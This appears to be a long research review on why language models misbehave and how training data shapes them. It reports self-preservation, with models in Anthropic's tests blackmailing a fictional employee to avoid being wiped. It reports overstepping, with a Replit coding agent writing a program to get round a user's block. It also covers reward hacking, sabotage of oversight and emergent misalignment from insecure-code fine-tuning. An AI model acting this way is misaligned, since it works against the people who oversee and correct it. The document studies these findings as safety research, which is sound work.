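### Why did Claude blackmail people in tests?

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional employee. In one version, an AI with the goal of serving American interests handles a company's email. It learns that an employee, Kyle, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

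Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for this behaviour in Claude 4. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded it by accident. It might have been a side effect of other training, such as training in skills. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI. They concluded that these gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, with no tools to use. They wrote that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction.

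The researchers give three main reasons. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI was given a name other than Claude, although the rate was still quite high as Claude. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about admirable AIs, none specifically about blackmail, significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. The models' behaviour also continued to improve during later reinforcement learning, which the researchers take as evidence that this stage was not the source of the problem.

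### Which training data helped

Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on examples of good behaviour helped much more when the examples included careful reasoning about ethics. They had Claude respond to thousands of invented situations much like the tests, kept the transcripts in which it behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Without the ethical reasoning, this helped surprisingly little. To get transcripts that included it, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, then deleted them before training.

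| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour in three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, a user has a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude helps them think it through. Claude is not in danger and has no tools, so the data are quite unlike the tests. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Before each answer was added to the data, Claude rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was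 19 percent.

Training directly on situations like the tests can also hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations very different from this training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have such training.

The researchers also trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about good AIs. A large, carefully built set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI setting boundaries, handling criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and narrated its thoughts.

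Fiction worked better here than it did for Tice and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why. Anthropic's stories described the AI's reasoning at length and came with documents about the same character, whereas the kindly AI in *Huckleberry Finn* is one of many characters in the book. Anthropic's models were also more capable, and may have been better at applying a story to a new situation.

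Even so, a model that has learned what Claude is like does not fully apply it to itself. After this training, models answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Self-fulfilling misalignment similarly requires a model to apply what it has learned about AIs in general to itself, and these results suggest that models do so only partly.

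### What would establish the cause?

The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* are good evidence that Anthropic's new training works on the company's tests. They are much weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a treatment can work without reversing the cause. The advice data contain no stories about endangered AIs, yet they reduced misbehaviour at least as effectively as anything else in the post.

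Changing the AI's name shows that safety training was partly tied to the name Claude. The behaviour that remains under another name could come from stories about AIs or from stories about people. Many people in novels and newspapers use a secret to save themselves. The test includes a threat, a deadline and an affair, so a model that continued it as a human thriller might well write the blackmail scene even if it had learned nothing from stories about AIs.

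Reinforcement learning is another possible cause of misaligned behaviour. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model's behaviour much more than pretraining does. It says that training on difficult tasks rewards models for finishing by almost any means, and that such models will treat rules as obstacles. The essay's example is a coding agent on the platform Replit that kept trying to change a file after its users had told it not to. When they blocked its access, it wrote a separate program to get round the block and tried to talk the users into making the change.

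The blackmail transcripts fit this account fairly well. Kutasov and colleagues quote one in which the model reasons that it can't serve American interests if Kyle wipes it, so it must stop him. Being switched off interferes with nearly any goal, and a capable system could work this out without a story to imitate. But a model's written reasoning may not be the cause of its action, and a fictional AI could plausibly reason the same way.

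Kutasov and colleagues reject the idea that reinforcement learning was the source of the misbehaviour, because behaviour improved during that training. However, the runs they describe used tasks chosen to teach harmlessness, which they expected to reduce misbehaviour. Those runs can't show what happens when a model trains for months on tasks that reward only success.

OpenAI's result on blackmail also counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Its model blackmailed less often after training on stories about misaligned AIs than without it. That model had no safety training and a different history from Claude, so the comparison is only suggestive.

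A direct test would pretrain two models capable of using tools, one with the usual text about AI and one without it, and give both the same post-training. If the second model blackmailed people much less often, text about AI would be a cause. Training a third model without only the fiction about AI would show whether science fiction in particular was a cause. The experiment with added stories also needs a better comparison, since Anthropic's baseline had no extra documents. A model trained on equally thoughtful stories about admirable people would show whether it matters that the stories are about AI. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories are necessary. Attribution methods could suggest which documents to remove, but with thousands of similar stories in the corpus, each would probably have a tiny score.

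AI Futures Project also relies on a 2025 experiment at Anthropic by Hu and colleagues. They trained Claude on invented documents claiming that Claude often engages in reward hacking, which means getting high scores by cheating instead of doing the task. Claude then cheated more often. Later training on behaviour removed most of the effect, though a slight increase remained in one condition. AI Futures Project concludes that text about AI matters only if it is unusually prominent and later training does little to counter it. The group has a stake in this, since it wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about a dangerous AI, and people had accused it of encouraging such behaviour in future models. Tice and colleagues used the scenario as a source for their test questions.

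The two positions overlap. If post-training usually dominates, pretraining matters most where post-training has gaps, and Anthropic says it left such a gap in Claude 4. The remaining disagreement is about how large these gaps will be in future models and what fills them.

### When later examples point the other way

Post-training data can also contradict what a model learned earlier, as in an experiment by Baines and colleagues with a fictional shipping charter. Their 8,192 example decisions fitted both the charter and a rule of choosing the cheapest crew. When 164 of them fitted only the cheapest-crew rule, charter-following fell from 90 to 13 percent. Those 164 examples held between 45,000 and 80,000 tokens, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, and the midtraining text was over 2,000 times as long.

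The result is less strange than this comparison makes it look. In the other 8,028 examples, both rules lead to the same choice, so those examples give no evidence about which rule to follow. The 164 examples that distinguish the rules all favour the cheapest crew. A model that always picks the cheapest crew gets all 8,192 examples right, while one that follows the charter gets 164 wrong, so fine-tuning lowers the loss by moving the model towards always picking the cheapest. It is surprising, though, that so much earlier text did so little to prevent this shift.

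The reverse experiment had a weaker effect. A model midtrained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time, and 164 examples that favoured the charter reduced this to 46 percent. Models of both kinds also followed their original rule less often with a set in which a tenth of the examples favoured each rule and the rest fitted both.

Conflicting examples also made the charter-trained model follow the charter less often as the required crew became more expensive, while a model with only ambiguous examples followed it about as often at every price. Questions about the models' values would not have revealed this change, since both still endorsed the charter in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that knew Claude's constitution better also blackmailed people less, but their fine-tuning data was not designed to favour a rival motive.

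Real post-training data may well contain such conflicts. In Chatbot Arena, voters were more likely to choose the agreeable reply even when the user's moral claim was invalid. A developer could train a model on thousands of documents describing an honest assistant and then undo some of the effect by training it on a fairly small number of votes for flattering replies.

### Rules without examples

Developers hope to use documents to teach behaviour they cannot demonstrate. Baines and colleagues tested this with a charter of seven clauses. The documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples, which this time always followed the charter, covered only five. Models fully learned those five from the examples alone. For the other two, midtraining on the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters, but only from 26 to 37 percent in a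 model with 27 billion.

Part of this gain came from worked examples in the documents. When the researchers replaced the examples for the two missing clauses with general descriptions, the gains shrank in both models. In a second invented setting, models learned "Python 4", a fictional programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons. Fine-tuning them on some of its rules made them follow the remaining rules less often than before.

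The type of post-training also mattered. In another model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter but still sent the cheapest crew.

Choosing crews for imaginary ships is very different from deciding whether to deceive somebody. Most conditions had only a single run. Baines and colleagues also expect that AI companies have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

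### Does midtraining on values last?

The best evidence that the effect can last comes from cases where later training agrees with the documents. Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on small Claude models and found that those trained on constitution documents kept their advantage throughout. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) reports experiments with documents that explain a developer's written rules for a model. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if their documents had explained the behaviour in the fine-tuning examples differently. In a post about the same work, Anthropic reports that models trained on 41 million tokens of such documents misbehaved less in agentic tests than models without them, for every amount of fine-tuning tested from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

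Two other 2026 studies that Baines and colleagues cite had more mixed results. Cho and colleagues found that midtraining on a constitution helped in several settings, but helped less when models had to resist pressure or a conflict after fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that midtraining can influence which traits a model picks up from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but that the effect depends on training settings and cues in the prompt.

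The effect may fade even without a conflict. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked good AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77 percent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers. The comparison is uneven, because the documents contained 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples of ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh claim in one passage that the effect survives later fine-tuning, but in the abstract they report that the advantage disappeared.

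The test had only 26 questions, and the set of documents was also small. Anthropic used tens of millions of tokens, and its later training was partly about good behaviour. Either difference could explain why its models kept more of what they had learned. An experiment that varied the number of documents and the amount of unrelated training separately could show which matters more.

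## Why can a narrow set of examples change a model's general character?

Developers usually choose fine-tuning examples to teach a model one task, but the examples can also change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. The clearest case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one bad thing starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A popular explanation is that the examples change which character from its training text the model imitates. This explains a lot, but several experiments from 2026 fit it poorly.

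### Harmful answers from insecure code

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the replies didn't mention them. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In some of the misaligned answers, the model said that AIs should enslave humans.

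In a control experiment, the replies contained the same insecure code, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. The resulting model did not become misaligned, so the effect depends on the user's request as well as the code.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models. They sampled 30 answers to each of the eight questions and had GPT-4o score them for alignment from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning better aligned.

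| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

In the two GPT models, secure code did no harm, so the drop must come from the flaws in the insecure code. The Qwen results are harder to interpret because secure code alone lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points and made many of its answers incoherent, and the judge could score only 140 of the 240 answers from the version of Qwen3.5 trained on insecure code. The effect also varies within model families. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Turner and colleagues found that among Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in versions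 specialised for programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model more misaligned than insecure code did. When a user asked the version trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

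Some harmful examples cause far more misalignment than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that one 5 percent subset of the harmful data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60 percent, while another of the same size produced only 20 percent.

### Examples as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the most developed version of the character-based explanation. It starts from the premise that predicting human writing requires some representation of the people in it. To plausibly continue a story in which Linda has asked David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model has to track what each of them wants and knows. Pretraining therefore gives a model a large repertoire of characters, such as real people, fictional villains and robots.

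Post-training uses conversations between a user and an AI assistant to refine one character, called the Assistant. Each example acts as evidence about this character. Training on a reply that a careless or malicious person would give makes the Assistant more like such a person in general.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, don't claim to have originated the idea. The pseudonymous writer janus argued in "Simulators" (2022) that a base model can simulate many characters and should not be confused with any of them. In "the void" (2025), another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, pointed out that when developers first asked base models to play an AI assistant, no such character existed in the models' training text, so the models had to fill in most of its personality.

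Bayes' rule shows how a few examples could have such a broad effect:

P(character | example) = P(example | character) × P(character) / P(example)

Suppose that a model gives some weight to each of three characters who might be writing the Assistant's replies. The numbers here are invented.

| Character | Weight at the start | Chance of adding an unrequested flaw | Weight after one flawed example | Weight after three |
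|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 94% | 1% | 34% | 0.02% |
| Sloppy programmer | 5% | 20% | 36% | 7% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 80% | 29% | 93% |

Suppose also that the saboteur gives harmful answers to half of all questions on other subjects, while the other two never do. The chance of a harmful answer then rises from 0.5 percent to 15 percent after one example and 46 percent after three. Examples that contain only code therefore make all the saboteur's other traits more likely.

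The control experiment fits this calculation. If a teacher asks for flawed code to show a class, all three characters would supply it about equally often, so the weights stay the same. Marks and colleagues also mention a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. After training, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late 1870s and most of the 1880s, when a writer might have used such names.

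This explanation also roughly fits results from mixed data. If between about 7 and 50 percent of a large set of examples are flawed, the sloppy programmer gets nearly all the weight, because the careful expert would make fewer mistakes and the saboteur would not leave so much code intact. Above 50 percent, the saboteur gets the most weight. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75 percent of its code examples were insecure, but not when 25 percent were. With subtly wrong health advice, however, 25 percent was enough to cause misalignment.

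These predictions depend heavily on the invented numbers. If sloppy programmers also added such flaws 80 percent of the time, the saboteur's weight after three examples would be 17 percent and the chance of a harmful answer 8 percent. Most insecure code on the web presumably comes from people who don't know better, so a sceptic can say that the account would have explained the absence of emergent misalignment just as easily. Defenders can answer that many flaws in the training data look deliberate. But without measurements of how often each kind of writer produces them, the account is better at explaining such results after the fact than at predicting them.

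Fine-tuning is also not literally Bayesian updating. After 6,000 examples, Bayes' rule would put nearly all the weight on one character, but real models behave much less consistently than that would imply. Marks and colleagues conclude that the view of fine-tuning as updating on evidence is somewhat too strong.

### Features for bad characters

If fine-tuning selects a character that the model learned in pretraining, the change should involve features that formed then. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such features in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into features, on text from GPT-4o's pretraining corpus. From its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data and tested how strengthening each one affected the model's answers.

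The feature with the most control over misalignment was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents. It also responded to prompts asking a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

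This feature's activity distinguished all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data were bad, although the model's answers still showed no misalignment.

Wang and colleagues found further signs of a persona in o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. They trained it by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and its written reasoning then sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy". The grader supplied only a score, with no wrong answers to copy. The researchers take this as a hint that broad misalignment is easy to bring about because the model already represents it.

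In the same year, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic approached the problem from the other side, by choosing a trait and looking for it inside the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes their method. Starting from a description of a trait, such as "evil", a program collects the model's internal states in replies that show the trait and in replies that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

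persona vector = average state with the trait − average state without it

new state = old state + α × persona vector

Increasing α above zero strengthens the trait, so sycophantic replies go from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery. A negative α suppresses the trait.

According to Marks and colleagues, training data, system prompts and examples in a prompt all shift a model along these same vectors, which supports the idea that fine-tuning and prompting can bring out the same traits. The "evil" vector also breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are active on pretraining text about those subjects.

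These experiments are strong evidence that features learned from the corpus help cause emergent misalignment, but weaker evidence that those features represent a character. Wang and colleagues selected features for their effect on misalignment, then named them based on the texts that activated them. A feature that represents hostile speech in general, rather than a villain, would also activate on a villain's lines. Several of their ten strongest features responded to sarcasm or satire, so some of the "evil" answers may be closer to attempts at humor than to malice.

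### Is the new character consistent?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergently misaligned models do not behave like a villain across many subjects, as they should if they had taken on a villain's character. They used the original model's internal states to measure how far each of 822 Chatbot Arena prompts lay from the average fine-tuning prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always falls as distance grows.

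Li and colleagues then compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models instructed to be evil in a system prompt. For the prompted models, the average correlation was −0.08. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation to similar inputs and not a switch to an evil persona.

The averages make the comparison look more decisive than it is. Among the four prompted models, the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in Olmo 3.1 it was as strong as in the fine-tuned version. The researchers also grouped prompts and averaged the scores within each group, which tends to make correlations look stronger. A defender of personas could also argue that a character may be tied to a setting, as Claude's safety training was partly tied to its name.

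Two other results from this study are harder to reconcile with a stable character. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question could change the average harm score of the answers by more than 50 points out of 100. The second result concerns a direction in the model's internal states that earlier work had linked to misalignment in general. In a version of Olmo 3.1 trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own misalignment direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent. The two kinds of bad data had evidently changed the model in different ways.

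In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether misaligned models describe themselves as misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, then showed each model descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. They also counted the questions each model answered harmfully at least once in ten attempts.

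| Fine-tuning data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Picked the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical or sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models also differed in how often they picked their own answers. Each had to choose which of two answers, one of them its own, it would be more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice picked its own harmful answers 99 percent of the time. The one trained on insecure code picked its own harmful answers 14 percent of the time and its own harmless ones 97 percent of the time.

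Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some data strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind the model's description of itself. Dishonesty could also explain why a harmful model denies being harmful, but we would then need to explain why training on bad legal advice produces a dishonest character while training on bad medical advice produces a frank one.

Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer a questionnaire about moral values ten times in each of 100 roles, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. GPT-4o chose either end of the scale in 19 percent of its answers before fine-tuning, 73 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 48 percent after fine-tuning on secure code. Part of the change therefore comes from fine-tuning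 on code of any kind.

Costa and Vicente also told the original models to answer the questionnaire as a toxic character, and those models gave care and fairness low ratings. The models trained on insecure code still rated both highly. If they had simply adopted a toxic persona like the ones in the test, their ratings should have fallen too.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues reach a similar view in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026). They asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times. Most models no longer named themselves or their developer reliably and gave many different answers, though GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still answered correctly. In nearly every case, the models also lost the ability to tell their own summaries of news articles from another model's.

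To test whether this confusion helps to cause misalignment, they trained two open models to answer at random when asked which summaries were their own. Adding this training before or after training on harmful data made the models more misaligned than the harmful data alone did. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, although training on random answers could also damage the models in other ways.

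The 2026 tests are evidence against the simplest version of the persona account, in which a model turns into a single coherent villain. They are consistent with a looser version, in which bad examples make several bad characters more likely at once and the model's behaviour varies among them. But a theory that allows any mixture of characters is hard to test, because almost any pattern of answers would fit some mixture.

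### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some training data can change a model's traits even though a reader would find nothing about character in it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this effect and called it subliminal learning. They gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those lists, the copy came to prefer owls too. Hughes (2026) reports in the Live Science article *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that models can pick up violent tendencies in the same way, from data that never mentions violence.

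The transfer generally failed when the two models had different starting points. This is a problem for the view that training examples change a model by giving it evidence about their author's character. If the numbers contained a clue that their author liked owls, any capable model should be able to use it.

A model with two parameters, a and b, shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose its preference for owls is a + b, its output on a number task is 2a − b, and both parameters start at zero. A developer increases the first copy's preference for owls by raising each parameter by 1. This also raises its output on the number task from 0 to 1.

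The developer then trains a second copy to output 1 on the number task. Training moves the parameters in the direction that increases this output fastest, (2, −1), until the output reaches 1 at a = 0.4 and b = −0.2. The second copy's liking for owls is now 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, although its training had nothing to do with owls.

The result holds for other values too. If the changes are small and the first copy's training followed the slope of its liking for owls, imitating any of its outputs will either raise the second copy's liking for owls or leave it unchanged. A model with a different starting point may use its parameters differently. If its liking for owls were b − a, for example, the same training on numbers would lower it by 0.6. The calculation does not require either model to guess who wrote the numbers.

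Either explanation could account for the results of an experiment by Tagade and colleagues. They made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it to express unpopular tastes in art and music, then collected its statements about itself. Fine-tuning the original GPT-4.1 on these statements made it slightly more misaligned than the model that had produced them. Fine-tuning it on the original model's statements about itself had no such effect. The misaligned model's statements describe a character, but the two models also shared a starting point, and the researchers mention subliminal learning as a possible cause. Training an unrelated model on the same statements would help to separate the two explanations. The difference matters because developers often train one model on text from another.

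### Habits that no character had

Reinforcement learning may also produce behaviour that doesn't come from any character in the corpus. Programs that started from random parameters and never trained on human games have learned to play chess and Go better than any person. Marks and colleagues accept that goal-directed behaviour can therefore arise without a persona. They still expect post-training to rely mostly on personas, because adapting a character the model already has is easier than building something new.

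Marks and colleagues also consider the argument that post-training mainly brings out abilities a model already has. The evidence is mixed. In one study they cite, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption methods, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect the argument to weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning. Their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that personas did not become a noticeably worse guide to behaviour in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

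Their example of deception without a deceiver shows what a persona account could miss. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. Training might turn Alice into a liar, or it might make the model switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user would get a false impression of what the system knows, although neither character has lied.

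It is still unclear how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. One extreme view is that the model has its own alien goals and only plays the Assistant. The opposite view is that the model is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.

Marks and colleagues describe a test in which a user flips a coin to decide between a probability puzzle (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the user's sentence about how the coin landed, it gave "heads" a probability of 88 percent and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically put the chances near 50 percent. Post-training had therefore changed how the model completed the user's text, which the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. This could mean that the model has preferences of its own, or that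 the Assistant's traits leak into other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think such results strongly favour either explanation.

Wang and colleagues provide a little evidence from reinforcement learning. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The rewards could have taught those habits directly, but the toxic persona feature was also more active than before, which suggests that training also drew on a character from the corpus.

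## How much of what the corpus taught can be changed or removed later?

Later training can change most of what a model says by default, but what the model learned earlier often stays in its parameters, and more training can bring it back. Some researchers conclude that post-training mostly selects from what a model learned in pretraining and adjusts the style. Others think it can teach new values and skills. Each view fits some of the evidence, and the result depends largely on the training method and the data.

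### Does post-training select or teach?

*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls the first view the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format and style to use with people. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and responses. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of cases.

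A thousand examples contain very little chemistry or history, so whatever the model knew about those subjects must have come from pretraining. But the result applies only to a small dataset, and a large one might still teach a model something new.

Jain and colleagues (2023) make the related claim that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves the underlying abilities in place, so more fine-tuning can quickly revive them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper on removing knowledge, quotes this claim at the start.

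Later training can add facts. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents to implant false facts in models, which then applied those facts in tasks that didn't mention them. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can add abilities, because it mostly works with answers the model already produces. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, for example, reinforcement learning taught an adapter none of the secrets.

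In 2025, Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average success rate while removing its ability to solve some problems. In an invented example, a base model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 1 percent. Reinforcement learning raises A to 90 percent and lowers B to zero, so the average success rate on a single attempt rises from 15.5 to 45 percent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92 percent chance of solving B, which the trained model never solves.

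*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reported a different result. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. The two findings are compatible if short training runs mostly sharpen existing abilities and long ones sometimes extend them. The distinction also matters less in practice than it may seem, because users gain an ability even when training only raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 900 in 1,000.

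### When do values change?

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the values of four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. The 550 test questions came from the PRISM conversations and included whether to stop immigration. Each saved checkpoint answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

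Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed a small Llama model's answers on immigration. Training on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and that share was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, barely changed the share of neutral answers but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points.

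These shifts match the data. About 72 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Nobody built either dataset to teach values. WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5, whose answers tend not to take sides, so the new model seems to have learned this neutrality along with the older model's way of answering.

The researchers then trained the models on preference data with three methods. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model learns from a reward model's scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model and makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. SimPO resembles DPO but mostly stops adjusting the model once the gap between the two responses is large enough.

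Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training changed values little or not at all, but their figures are less uniform. After training on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, no stance on abortion changed by more than 13 points. The supportive share on climate change, however, rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, more than training on Alpaca had raised the supportive share on immigration.

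The researchers attribute the general stability of the models' values to the preference data, because the two responses in a pair usually differ in length or tone and seldom in values. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO on these pairs raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred responses agreed with its existing leaning. When the preferred responses opposed that leaning, the model moved only partway toward their position.

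Proximal policy optimization (PPO) had almost no effect on the model's responses about immigration, though weakening the penalty for departing from the original model allowed larger changes. PPO also depends on a reward model, which can inherit leanings from the base model it was built on.

These experiments show when stances change, but not whether training teaches the model new responses or makes it more likely to give ones it could already write. A base model can already write a neutral answer about immigration, so a rise in neutral answers may not mean that training taught the model anything new. Bhatia and colleagues did not measure what pretraining contributed.

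### Training on opposing opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu and colleagues controlled the mixture of opinions more closely. They took questions from OpinionQA on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers. The groups were defined by political party for 200 questions, by education for 156 and by religion for 104. They trained models on 25 rewordings of each question in one part of this set and left the rest out of training.

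For each pair of groups, they made 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They used three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. All five training paths began with supervised fine-tuning. One ended there, and the other four added DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

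The researchers scored each model by its agreement with the first group:

agreement = answers matching group 1 / answers matching either group

If 140 of the model's answers match the Democrats' and 60 match the Republicans', its agreement with Democrats is 0.7. If the share of Democratic answers in the training data was 0.6, the model has exaggerated the imbalance by 0.1.

When models answered directly, every path exaggerated the imbalance of opinion in the data on questions that the training had covered. Greedy decoding exaggerates somewhat by itself, but the pattern remained when the researchers used the full probabilities. When the models reasoned in writing first, their rates of agreement stayed close to the proportions in the data. On questions left out of training, the models still moved towards the more common opinion, but by less, and the effect levelled off once that opinion made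 up more than about 70 percent of the data.

The researchers then tried to undo these preferences. They took 11 versions of the Llama model, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each one further on every mixture.

| Training path | Exaggeration of the imbalance | Restoring balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Strong | A second round on roughly balanced data was enough |
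| Supervised, then DPO | Strong | An extreme preference needed a clear majority of opposing opinions |
| Supervised, then GRPO | Weak | Failed in the most extreme case |
| Supervised, then DPO, then GRPO | Weakest | Failed from some starting points and kept the most of the old preference |
| Supervised, then GRPO, then DPO | Strong | Failed from some starting points |

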